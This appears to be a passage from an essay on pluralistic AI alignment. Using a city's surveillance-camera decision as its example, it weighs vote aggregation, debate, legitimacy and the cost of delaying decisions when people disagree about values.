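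A single figure can also hide how people disagree. If half the residents have a rate of 2 and the other half a rate of 6, nobody has the average rate of 4. *Justice After Identity* raises this problem about moderate answers, which can hide clusters of people with incompatible values. Spizzirri similarly criticises the common practice of training on many people's combined preferences, because majorities and averages suppress minority values.

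Combining several judges' answers can help a lot with factual questions. When Carro and colleagues combined human judges' answers by weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards, the best result of any of their group methods. They could measure this because the questions had known answers. When judges weigh assaults against wrongful stops, giving some people's votes extra weight already means deciding whose values matter more. Equal votes could still leave most of the harm with the people police stop most often, who may be a small minority.

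The usual definition of alignment, "acting in accordance with human values," doesn't resolve this because it leaves open whose values are the target, as *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out. In practice, AI companies write the policies that their models learn to follow. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic have begun using public deliberation to guide those policies, but neither has fully incorporated the results.

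Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that developers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than the one true moral theory. He discussed three ways to find them. People might already agree on some principles, such as basic human rights, for different reasons. They might choose principles without knowing their own position in society, an idea from Rawls. Or they might combine their views through voting or a similar procedure.

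In the camera case, agreement on rights could rule out cameras that single out one ethnic group. A resident who didn't know whether they were more likely to suffer an assault or a wrongful stop couldn't choose a rate out of self-interest. But two such residents might still disagree about how bad it is to be stopped, so the city would probably need a vote. It would then have to choose a voting method, as the example of the five judges shows.

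In *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025), Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that people who disagree with an AI system's controversial moral output need a good reason to accept it. The reason might be epistemic (the system is likely to be right) or political (the output comes from a legitimate process). They think crowdsourcing, training on human feedback and constitutional AI provide neither kind of reason.

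Debate could give residents an epistemic reason to accept the figure of 3.5, because an opponent had a strong motive to find a mistake in it. It gives them less reason to accept a judge's rate of 4, for which they would need a political reason, such as an elected council having chosen the rate after a public hearing. A very persuasive debate can't replace that political reason, because the residents who lost the argument can't check whether they should have lost.

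### Doing nothing

Irving and Askell also recommend falling back on inaction when people disagree about a question. If a system finds that a question depends on such a disagreement, it can look for an action that is reasonable to all sides, or leave the question for people to deliberate further. They expect delay to be safe, even if it isn't the best choice, because it leaves the world as it would have been without a powerful AI system.

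It is good advice to look for an action that is reasonable on all sides. For example, residents with any permissible rate could support the restricted cameras as an improvement on the patrols.

Keeping the current policy during deliberation favours some values over others. If the city uses patrols now, each month of delay brings about seven more assaults and 23 fewer wrongful stops than the original cameras would have. Delay then favours liberty over safety, which is the trade-off the city was trying to decide. If the city already had the cameras, delay would favour safety. Residents who lose from the current policy can fairly say that the city has taken a side against them.

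Irving and Askell were thinking mainly of decisions that might be catastrophic, where their argument is much stronger. If one option can't be undone and the other leaves both open, people who are unsure have a reason to wait that doesn't depend on a precise exchange rate between the values. Waiting has no such advantage for the city, because it can install cameras later or take them down again, and the harm to people assaulted during the delay can't be undone.

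*Wei Dai's Shortform* supports delay on a far larger scale. Dai thinks that without a long pause in AI development, perhaps of several decades, people probably can't reduce some of its risks to an acceptable level, partly because they would first have to solve hard philosophical problems. The same objection applies, because although a pause protects future people from mistakes about values, it postpones any benefits AI would bring to people alive now, some of whom will die before it ends.

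AI may influence further deliberation too. A city that invited comments on the cameras could receive thousands and ask a language model to summarise them. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites research by Zhu and colleagues in which such summaries systematically underrepresented minority views and changed with the order of the comments. If few comments came from people the police had wrongly stopped, the summary might barely mention them, and the council might settle on a higher rate than if it had read the comments themselves.
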